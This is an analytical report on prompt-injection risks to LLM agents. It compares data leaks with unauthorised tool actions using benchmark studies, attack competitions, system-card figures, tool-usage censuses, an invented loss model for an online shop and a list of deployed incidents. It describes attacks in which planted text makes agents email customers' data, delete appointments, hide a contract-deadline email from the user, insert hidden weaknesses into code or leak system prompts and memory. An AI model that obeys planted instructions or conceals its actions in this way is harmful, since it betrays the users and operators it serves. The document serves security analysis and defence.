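Some models protect certain kinds of data much better than others. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection. While an agent worked on one of 16 tasks for a customer, it read a planted message asking it to email the customer's data to an outsider. The message asked for one of four sets of data:

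- the account balance and address
- the balance and password
- the balance, password and address
- the password alone

The request for the password alone failed every time on five of the six models, all except Llama 4. The request that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4. The researchers think safety training is the likely reason. In their sample replies, models gave the balance but withheld the password on security grounds. The researchers found a similar pattern with other highly sensitive data, a category that included passport and card numbers.

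This may help explain why so many models in the Nevan study revealed a code with no stated purpose, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

Models sometimes disclosed the password when it was requested along with other data. With one other item in the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed it in three of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 in two. With two other items, four of the six models disclosed it at least once, but GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that bundling the password with other data makes leaks more likely. That is plausible, but the numbers are small and the effect varied between models.

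The models' caution seems to depend on how sensitive the data is, rather than on who will receive it. A bank has no more reason to email a stranger a customer's balance than the customer's password. In the Claws study's terms, the agent has access to both but no authority to send them.

The researchers later expanded the test to 48 tasks. Without an added defence, GPT-4o leaked data in 11.4% of cases, compared with 7.8% on the original 16 tasks. Attacks succeeded more often when the customer's own task was to look up account information than when it was to make a payment. In a lookup task, the malicious request is close to what the agent is already doing, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models are easier to lead through tools with related functions.

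The leak rates probably overstate how much an outsider would receive. The scoring code for the broader tests counts a value as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or in the log of the relevant function. An agent that told the customer their own balance could therefore count as leaking it, even if it sent no email.

### Taking other users' requests from memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested MEXTRA, an attack on stored history, against two agents running on GPT-4o. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, and the other shops on a simulated website.

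Both agents store past requests with the solutions that worked. For each new request, the software finds the *k* most similar old ones and adds them to the context as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks the agent to output those examples in a form that suits the agent's normal work. The shopping agent can't write a reply, so it typed other people's requests into the website's search box, which again put the leaked text in the argument of a tool call.

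Each agent had 200 stored requests. With 30 attack prompts, the researchers obtained 50 different requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. If an agent retrieves *k* requests per prompt, *n* prompts can reveal at most *n* × *k*. The medical agent retrieved four at a time and the shopping agent three, so taking all 200 would require at least 50 and 67 prompts respectively. This limit has the same form as *H*(*S*)/*L*, but it counts whole records instead of bits.

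The attack fell short of the maximum mainly because different prompts kept retrieving the same stored requests. The 30 prompts brought only 55 different requests into the medical agent's context, and the agent revealed 50 of them. The shopping agent revealed 26 of the 27 that reached its context. Because the models disclosed nearly everything they received, the retrieval software did the most to limit the leak.

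The attacker generally stole more requests when the agent stored more history. When the memory grew from 50 requests to 500, the number stolen rose from 31 to 59 on the medical agent and from 18 to 34 on the shopping agent, though the share of the medical agent's memory that was stolen fell from 62% to 12%. Retrieving more examples at once had a larger effect. The medical agent revealed eight requests when it retrieved one example at a time and 59 when it retrieved five.

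These results depend on all users sharing one memory. If each user had a separate memory, an attacker could recover only their own requests. The shop could protect its customers this way without making its model better at refusing.

### How fetching raises the ceiling

In the Claws study, no call could leak more than four personal values, because the prompt contained only four. ContextLeak could likewise leak only what was already in the agent's context. In the Gmail demonstration, the secret was still in the user's Drive when the attack began, and the planted email made the agent fetch it, so the limit was everything the agent could open in the Drive. For MEXTRA, the limit was the whole memory, even though only three or four records entered the context at a time.

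Tools therefore extend the limit on what an agent can leak from the information it starts with to anything it can fetch. Stricter privacy instructions made leaks less frequent in the Claws study and the Gmail demonstration, but did not change that limit.

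## Tests that measure leakage and unauthorised action side by side

To learn whether their support agent is more likely to give away customers' records or to pay out fraudulent refunds, the online shop's managers would need a test that counts both leaks and unauthorised actions. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition that counted both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several AI laboratories sponsored it.

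### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with $171,800 in prizes, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools and a forbidden outcome for participants to bring about. Participants could attack directly or indirectly. For indirect attacks, the competition's software inserted their text into a tool result. Some scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, some used a vote by three LLMs on whether the conversation met the criteria, and some used both.

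The scenarios fell into four categories. Two of them, confidentiality breaches and prohibited actions, roughly correspond to leaking information and misusing tools. The other two were prohibited content, such as malicious code, and conflicting objectives, in which the agent adopts a goal that overrides its rules.

| Category | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
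| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

Direct attacks caused leaks nearly twice as often as unauthorised actions, while indirect attacks caused actions more often than leaks. Indirect attacks caused leaks 3.8 times as often as direct attacks did, and actions 8.8 times as often.

In the last column, leaks have a slightly higher overall rate than actions, probably because of the mix of attacks. If that column pools all the sessions, about 42% of the sessions aimed at leaks were indirect, compared with 36% of those aimed at actions. If 42% had been indirect in both categories, the overall rate for actions would have been 18.0%, higher than the rate for leaks.

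### Why the order reverses

In a direct attack, an agent may leak information just by replying, but a prohibited action also requires a tool call, which the agent's instructions may clearly forbid. When an agent reads planted text, it is already calling tools for its user, and one more call may look like part of the user's task.

The example scenarios Zou and colleagues published suggest a second explanation: it is probably harder to make an agent break a rule its system prompt repeats than to make it do something the rules barely mention. In a direct scenario, the attacker had to get an email agent to send spam to at least ten people, although its system prompt banned spam several times. In an indirect scenario, a calendar assistant looked up weekend events for its user, and the attacker had to plant text in one event's description that would make it delete all the user's appointments for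 2025. Its system prompt mentioned deleting events only when the user asks, but all five of its numbered rules were about keeping its instructions and session details secret.

The competition's results can't show how much either explanation contributes, because each figure in the table comes from a different set of scenarios. If the organisers happened to write easy scenarios for indirect actions, the table would look the same.

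Participants also chose what to attack. The prizes partly rewarded the total number of successes, so participants had a reason to focus on scenarios where attacks were already working. A high success rate could therefore mean that a category was easy to attack or that skilled attackers spent more time on it.

Another difficulty is that Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, and participants could make several attempts in one session. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but the success rate per session was 12.7% across all categories. If participants made more attempts per session when they planted text, the indirect rates would be higher even if each attempt was no more likely to work.

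The indirect rates probably also overstate what an outsider could achieve against a real product, because participants saw how the agent responded to their planted text and could reword it.

The two categories also overlap. In one confidentiality scenario, a user had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. The agent had instructions never to look up anyone but the current user, so the leak began with an unauthorised tool call. The results are good evidence that indirect attacks were much more effective than direct ones for both aims in this competition, but weaker evidence that indirect attackers find it easier to cause unauthorised actions than leaks.

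### Attacks that must stay hidden from the user

Gray Swan later ran a competition that used only indirect attacks, and the results were published in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

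In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and an LLM scored the reply. In one example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

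Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. Attackers succeeded at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios against Gemini, but in only 13 against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 4.82% for tool-use agents, 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents.

Requiring concealment makes the rates lower than those for harmful action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on its reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that produced the harmful action passed both checks, which implies it acted in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Concealment matters most when the user could still undo the damage. If the shop's agent has already sent a refund to a thief, telling the user may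 not get the money back.

Dziemian and colleagues give success rates by model and type of agent, but not by scenario, so their results can't be sorted into leaks and changes to a system. Their examples include both. Some planted text was meant to make agents send a financial statement to outsiders or upload a project's files to another server. Other text was meant to make them open a garage door, insert a hidden weakness into a program, or post a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars. Most of the published examples are changes, but that doesn't show which kind succeeded more often.

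The 2026 rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 27.1% average for indirect attacks in 2025, because the later competition divided successes by attempts instead of sessions, also required concealment, and used different models and scenarios. The denominator also matters within the 2026 data. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges, and successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

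Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters around their models. An outside attacker would have to discover or guess much of this information and might also face those filters.

### Sensitive reads and unsafe changes in one agent

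The competitions used different agents for different goals. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) tested one kind of agent for both leakage and unauthorised action. The agent helped run a computer network. It received a task from an operator, such as finding out why data was getting lost, along with a ticket, log or chat message that could contain an attacker's text. It then chose one of six simulated tools.

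Most of the tools, such as those for reading logs or opening a ticket, were fairly harmless. One changed the network's configuration, which was unsafe without approval. Another showed the network's internal layout, which was unsafe in scenarios where that information was sensitive. The researchers ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small open models, 240 tests in total.

Without a defence, the agent chose an unsafe tool in 198 tests, or 82.5%. It did so in every test where the risk was exposing sensitive information and in 80% of those where the risk was an unsafe configuration change. This difference is weak evidence that leaks are easier to cause, because the 100% figure comes from only 12 tests (four scenarios run on three models). The agent chose an unsafe tool in 186 of the other 228 tests, or 81.6%. If the true rate for leaks were also 81.6%, the agent would choose an unsafe tool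 in all 12 tests about 9% of the time.

The 12 failures are also an early stage of a leak. Each test ended after one tool call, so the agent opened the network map but didn't send it to anyone, and an outsider would still need a way to get it out. An unapproved configuration change, by contrast, would cause damage as soon as the software ran the call.

A written warning told the agent that the ticket or log was untrusted and listed the approvals required before changing the configuration. With the warning, the rate of unsafe configuration changes fell from 80% to 25%, but the agent still exposed sensitive information in 11 of the 12 tests. This may be because the warning set conditions for configuration changes but not for sensitive reads. Blocking the configuration tool altogether did not prevent any of the 12 sensitive reads.

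The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the percentages don't apply to current products. The results are more useful as a warning to developers who check only write tools for dangerous permissions.

InjecAgent, a set of tests that Zhan and colleagues published in 2024, had already divided indirect attacks into direct harm and data stealing. Its original attacks are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use them as a baseline for newer methods. They succeeded in 34.1% of direct harm cases and 47.0% of data stealing cases in *ContextLure* (November 2026), a study of attacks that exploit an agent's earlier conversation.

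Theft was therefore easier than harmful action in that test, while the opposite was true for indirect attacks in the 2025 competition. This disagreement suggests that which is easier depends heavily on how researchers write the scenarios. A fairer comparison, which none of these tests made, would give attackers the same agent, the same place to plant text and the same number of tries, and randomly assign them to cause either a leak or an unauthorised action.

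### What laboratories report about newer models

AI laboratories publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, while the earlier model in the comparison resisted 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

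These are very large improvements, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. A model may resist the kind of attacker it trained with better than it resists people using other methods. OpenAI had Gray Swan test the model too, which is a useful check on this.

OpenAI's figures, like the results of the 2025 competition, show that indirect attacks work more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6 and cautions that such success rates are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

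Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. It reports other injection results separately for coding, computer use and browser use.

Dividing results by route or by type of agent doesn't separate leaks from actions. A successful attack on a browser agent could reveal the user's address or buy something the user didn't want, and either would count as one failure in the same total. The shop's managers can use these figures to judge whether a model is likely to follow planted text, but not to compare the risk to customers' records with the risk of false refunds.

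A small change to a test can alter how models compare. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, placing identical malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, moving the text reversed which model looked safer.

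A company that chose a model using only tests on tool outputs could therefore pick the wrong one for an agent that uses tools from unknown suppliers. The rate for outputs is more relevant to the shop, which writes its own tool descriptions but reads text from thousands of customers.

### From a success rate to a risk

An attack success rate depends on what counts as success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two methods of judging to the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The rates of complete success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%. Including runs in which the agent partly complied raised the totals to 7.6% under one method and 12.6% under the other. Partial compliance may matter more for leaks than for actions, because an attacker can use part of a customer list but usually gains nothing from an incomplete refund request.

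The rate also leaves out the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The lowest success rate in the 2026 competition was 0.5%, and at that rate a single attempt will almost certainly fail. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. That chance first exceeds 50% at 139 attempts. The table applies the same formula to other rates from the competitions and system cards.

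| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (direct attacks on GPT-6 Astra) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.21% (indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition) | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 competition) | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one planted text in 200 always works on the shop's agent and the other 199 never do, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who plants 1,000 different texts is almost certain to succeed at least once. An attacker who plants the same text 1,000 times has a 0.5% chance of succeeding every time and otherwise never succeeds. The average number of successes is five in both cases.

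Real results fall between these extremes. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded. The attacks often failed on the same model, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who finds a working text therefore has a far higher chance of success on the next try than the average rate.

Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card, show how far off the simple formula can be. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level after about eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. Apparently, some tasks were easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed. The safeguards lowered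 the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without them.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked elsewhere. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 of the best attacks from the 2025 competition and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than for new attacks because each of these attacks had already succeeded at least once, but an attacker can start from a similar list.

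A customer can send the shop's agent hundreds of chat messages in an evening unless the software limits them, but has to place a new order each time they want to plant text in a delivery note. A direct attack can therefore be a larger threat than an indirect one, even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. In the 2026 competition, hiding one email and inserting a hidden weakness into a program each counted as one success. Leaking one address would also count the same as leaking the whole customer database.

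Suppose 1,000 attacks on the shop's refund tool produce five successes. If the payment software limits each refund to $50, the shop loses at most $250. Without a limit, one success could empty the shop's account. The success rate is 0.5% in both cases. Similarly, five successful leaks might reveal five customers' records or all 100,000, depending on how many the lookup tool can return at once.

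## Usage data: how agents' tools have changed since 2024

The harm from a hijacked agent depends on what its tools can do, so the risk can grow even while each attack becomes less likely to succeed. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each published evidence on what agents' tools do in practice. AISI counted downloads of public tools and found a large shift towards tools that take actions. Anthropic examined agents' tool calls and judged very few of them irreversible.

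### The rise of tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the AISI study, covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. The tools date from November 2024, when the protocol came out, to February 2026. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into three classes based on each tool's name, description and inputs. The download shares in the table cover the whole period.

| Class | Examples | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
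|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: the tool gathers information | Searching the internet, querying a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: the tool analyses or plans | Running a calculation, breaking a task into steps | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: the tool changes something outside the agent | Editing a file, sending an email, transferring cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Human checkers with degrees in machine learning, who labelled samples themselves, agreed with the model's choice of class 81% of the time.

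Perception tools are roughly what earlier sections called read tools. Action tools include both write tools and send tools, since Stein counts sending an email as an action. A rise in action tools can therefore also make leaks worse, by giving attackers a way to send stolen data out.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute ready-made software to programmers. These counts were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and GitHub, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

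Downloads of perception and reasoning tools also grew, although both classes lost share. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Even if none of the January downloads were action tools, downloads of perception and reasoning tools grew about 60-fold. Agents probably gained access to much more information during this period, as well as more ways to act.

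### Browsers, computers and payments

Most of the growth in action tools came at first from tools for particular programs, and later from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads included some ability to act. The checkers agreed with the model only 72% of the time about which servers were general-purpose, so these figures are less reliable than those for the three classes.

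Counting an agent's tools understates what it can do if one of them is a browser. A browser tool can read a page, send text to a site's owner through a form, and buy things. An agent can therefore leak data using only this tool, and it may also be able to make payments if the user has signed in to a bank.

In tests for *APEX-Harm* (2026), a study of agents in simulated workplaces, agents running on Gemini 3.8 made 8,700 tool calls over 180 runs, and 87.6% of them ran code. The agents used code to search files and inspect spreadsheets even though they had separate tools for both, so taking away the spreadsheet tool would have done little to limit what they could read.

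Limits are also harder to set on general-purpose tools. The online shop can cap a refund tool at $50 per order, but a browser tool only clicks and types, so software that checks its calls would have to work out which click issues a refund. Stein similarly points out that a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware.

The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase was roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in all public tools over the same period. Some of these servers may be unable to move money. Stein describes them in the text as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption covers servers with any payment tool, which could include one that only displays invoices. The growth still matters because many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken or fraudulent payment is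 hard to reverse.

### What download counts miss

Download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool. They rise each time a developer installs a server on a new virtual machine, but not when an office worker uses a hosted tool all day. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. About 90% of the downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work.

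The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has two tools that read and eight that act, 80% of the counted uses are actions, even if the agent only ever reads. A few popular servers could account for much of the shift, because 13 servers received 79.3% of the NPM downloads.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, reports that agents make more than five million calls to its MCP server every working day, and that nearly a third of them write something, such as a new task or a status update. These figures cover only one company's service, but they suggest that agents that can act may still use most of their calls to read.

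A larger gap is that both censuses leave out the private tools that companies build for their own systems. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) describes a May 2026 census that found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, nearly four times as many tools as Stein found, but it too covers only public directories. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies' internal MCP servers get more use than public ones. The shop's refund tool would be internal, so neither census would include it.

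Download counts also don't show which tools the same agent has, so they can't be used to count leak routes.

### What Anthropic saw agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 by software that other companies and developers had built on Claude. Claude read each call with its surrounding context and estimated how risky it was and how much oversight the agent had.

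About 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When researchers checked Claude's classifications, the calls it classified as having no human involved were nearly always correct, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks and 87% on the simplest ones. Some customers may have people review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. The sample also includes security tests, which seem to account for several of the riskiest groups of calls.

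Anthropic judged each call separately, which makes leaks hard to find. If the shop's agent looks up a customer's record and then emails it to a stranger, the lookup is part of the leak, but by itself it changes nothing and seems harmless.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. This compares beginners with experienced users, so it doesn't show that approval declined over time.

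Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise an hour of programming, where the user can usually undo a mistake. It gives less protection against an attack that needs only one tool call, such as issuing a refund, because the call finishes before anyone can interrupt.

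### Why the two sets of figures don't conflict

Stein's figures describe what agents could do, while Anthropic's describe what they did. These can differ because an agent may have ten action tools installed and use only one.

Most actions are also reversible. Editing a file counts as an action, but a programmer can usually restore the old version. If 65% of all calls were actions and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible, about 1.2% of actions would be irreversible.

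A low share of irreversible calls is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but much less so about attacks. Even if only 0.1% of the shop agent's normal calls issue refunds, an attacker who takes control can call the refund tool immediately. The agent's list of tools is therefore a better guide than its usage data to what an attacker could do.

### Changes since February

Human approval now looks like a weaker safeguard than the February figures suggested. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. As of June, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

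Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the participants refused it. They weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result suggests that a person involved in a call may be unlikely to stop it if it's harmful.

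In August, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In October, it announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change. The February approval figures therefore describe a practice that is already less common.

Data from security companies suggests that agents' authority is growing elsewhere too, though these companies sell products for controlling agents. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Labs found MCP software in 22% of its customers' environments in August, up from 16.7% in January.

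### Expected losses for the shop's agent

More tools and less approval increase what an attacker could do, while better models reduce the chance of each attack succeeding. A simple formula combines the two effects:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The shop can apply it separately to leakage and unauthorised action, and should sort attacks by the harm they cause. An attack that hijacks the agent to email out customer records would therefore count as leakage.

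**All the numbers in this example are invented.** If each stage of the agent's development adds 1,000 attempts a year to cause a leak and 1,000 to cause an unauthorised action, and 2% of each succeed, then each stage adds 20 leaks and 20 unauthorised actions a year. The totals include the losses from earlier stages.

| Stage | Cost of each new leak | Total leakage loss per year | Cost of each new action | Total action loss per year |
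|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | $5 | $100 | $2 | $40 |
| Also read customer records | $100 | $2,100 | $5 | $140 |
| Also send email | $400 | $10,100 | $150 | $3,140 |
| Also issue refunds | $0 | $10,100 | $600 | $15,140 |

The email tool adds $8,000 (20 × $400) to leakage and $3,000 to action. The refund tool adds $12,000 to action and nothing to leakage, so action exceeds leakage only at the last stage.

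### What changes the order

The action total exceeds the leakage total here only if the refund tool adds more than $6,960 a year, or $348 per successful attack. If the payment software capped refunds at $300, the action total would be $9,140, still below leakage. But the cap wouldn't limit the number of attempts. If the prospect of refunds drew 1,200 attempts instead of 1,000, there would be 24 successes and the action total would rise to $10,340, above leakage.

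A new read tool can make leakage more costly than unauthorised action again. Suppose the shop, with no refund cap, lets the agent read the identity documents that customers upload when they buy age-restricted goods. The agent can leak these documents through the email tool it already has. If this adds 20 leaks a year at $500 each, the yearly cost of leakage rises to $20,100, while the cost of unauthorised action stays at $15,140.

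Rare disasters can also reverse the order. A 1% chance each year of leaking the whole customer database, at a cost of $1 million, would add $10,000 to the expected leakage loss, roughly doubling the leakage total in the table.

A lower attack success rate can offset the losses that new tools add. In the table, the refund tool raises the combined loss from $13,240 to $25,240. If the shop also switched to a better model, and the success rate fell from 2% to about 1.05%, the combined loss would stay at $13,240. To offset both the email and refund tools, the rate would have to fall about 11-fold.

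Some measured improvements are larger than that. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell about 18-fold between an earlier model and GPT-6 Astra. Other improvements are smaller. Anthropic reports that, in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review of its actions. A threefold improvement like this would not make up for both tools.

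A lower success rate that reduces both losses in the same proportion doesn't change which is larger. It also helps less if attackers respond by trying more often. If the success rate falls 18-fold but attackers use automated tools to make 18 times as many attempts, the expected loss stays the same.

### Replacing the invented numbers

The number of attempted attacks is the hardest figure to find. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Many of the injections they collected, from this search and two smaller sources, had purposes other than theft, with about 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI bots. SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers saw malicious injections on the web rise by 32% between November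 2025 and February 2026.

To learn how many customers plant text in delivery notes, the shop would need to search its own records and sort the results by aim, because these counts don't measure that. The search would still miss attempts with unfamiliar wording, as the web study does.

To find out how often attacks succeed, the shop would need to test leaks and unauthorised actions separately on its own agent, with its real tools and permissions, because published rates vary too much to substitute. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injected instructions in up to 8% of tests when they received a page as plain text, but in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

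Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a survey by the security company 1Password in which 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in outside content. This figure doesn't measure how many attempts failed or how much harm the successful ones did.

Researchers have begun to grade how much harm attacks do, as well as count how many succeed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 6 based on the worst action the agent took. Permanently deleting a file scores 3, sharing a file with another party scores 5, and sending data out and then deleting the record of it scores 6. When the researchers applied the scale to AgentDojo, one defence had an attack success rate of 0% but let through a harmful action that the usual scoring missed.

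The grades rank harms but don't measure losses, so a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the loss of a score of 3. To measure its losses, the shop would need records of unrecovered refunds, fines, and the staff time spent on each leak. The losses may be growing as people give agents more valuable work. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026. A task's value is only a rough guide to the loss an attack on it would cause.

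Estimating losses across many companies would also require data on which tools each agent has and whose permissions it uses. Many workplace agents run with the access of the employee who created them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Two agents with the same email tool can therefore have very different access if a trainee set up one and the finance director set up the other.

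## Incidents and attacks found in deployed systems

Most published attacks on deployed LLM agents are demonstrations by security researchers to show that a product is vulnerable. A few are real attacks, including one in May 2026 that moved cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000.

### Attacks that produced only text

In 2023, researchers tried an attack called HouYi on 36 commercial AI applications, including the note-taking service Notion. Serpa and colleagues report in a list of incidents that 31 of the applications were vulnerable and that ten vendors confirmed the flaws. The researchers obtained secret system prompts and unrestricted use of the underlying models. Unrestricted use can cost a developer money even if the prompt is worthless, because the developer pays for the model's replies.

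Outsiders have since extracted and published the system prompts of many products. Collections on GitHub contain system prompts and tool details for the coding agents Cursor and Devin and more than 30 other products. Users have starred these collections more than 137,000 times.

Serpa and colleagues mention no theft or damage resulting from a published prompt, but this is weak evidence that publication was harmless. An attacker who used a prompt to prepare an injection would have no reason to say so, and a developer would struggle to prove that a competitor had copied its wording.

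Other text-only attacks made, or tried to make, a system write something false or misleading. In 2023, someone got a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to accept $1 for a new car and call the deal legally binding. The vendor withdrew the chatbot, and Serpa and colleagues record no sale. In 2025, researchers at 14 universities hid requests for positive reviews in their own papers, in case a reviewer used AI. This was a real attempt at indirect injection, but the list doesn't record whether it changed any reviews.

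A text-only attack can still lead to a loss if the reader acts on the text. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a demonstration on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and puts an injection in the payment's description. When the customer asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and writes a personalised phishing message. The attack doesn't require the assistant to have a payment tool, because the customer can make payments. Text in a delivery note could mislead the shop's staff in the same way.

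### Private data carried out of assistants

The table lists six demonstrations of how an outsider could get private data out of an office assistant or chatbot. Serpa and colleagues describe the Slack case. The security news site The Hacker News describes EchoLeak and the GitHub case in a July 2026 article, and Reprompt and ZombieAgent in an earlier one. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the Grok case.

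| Product | Where the attacker put the text | How the data left | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | A message in a public channel | A link that carried the data | Private channels |
| GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 | A public issue | The agent's own access to GitHub | A private repository |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | An email | An automatic transfer, with no click | Internal files |
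| Microsoft Copilot (Reprompt), January 2026 | A link to Copilot itself | Requests to the attacker's server | The user's files and personal details |
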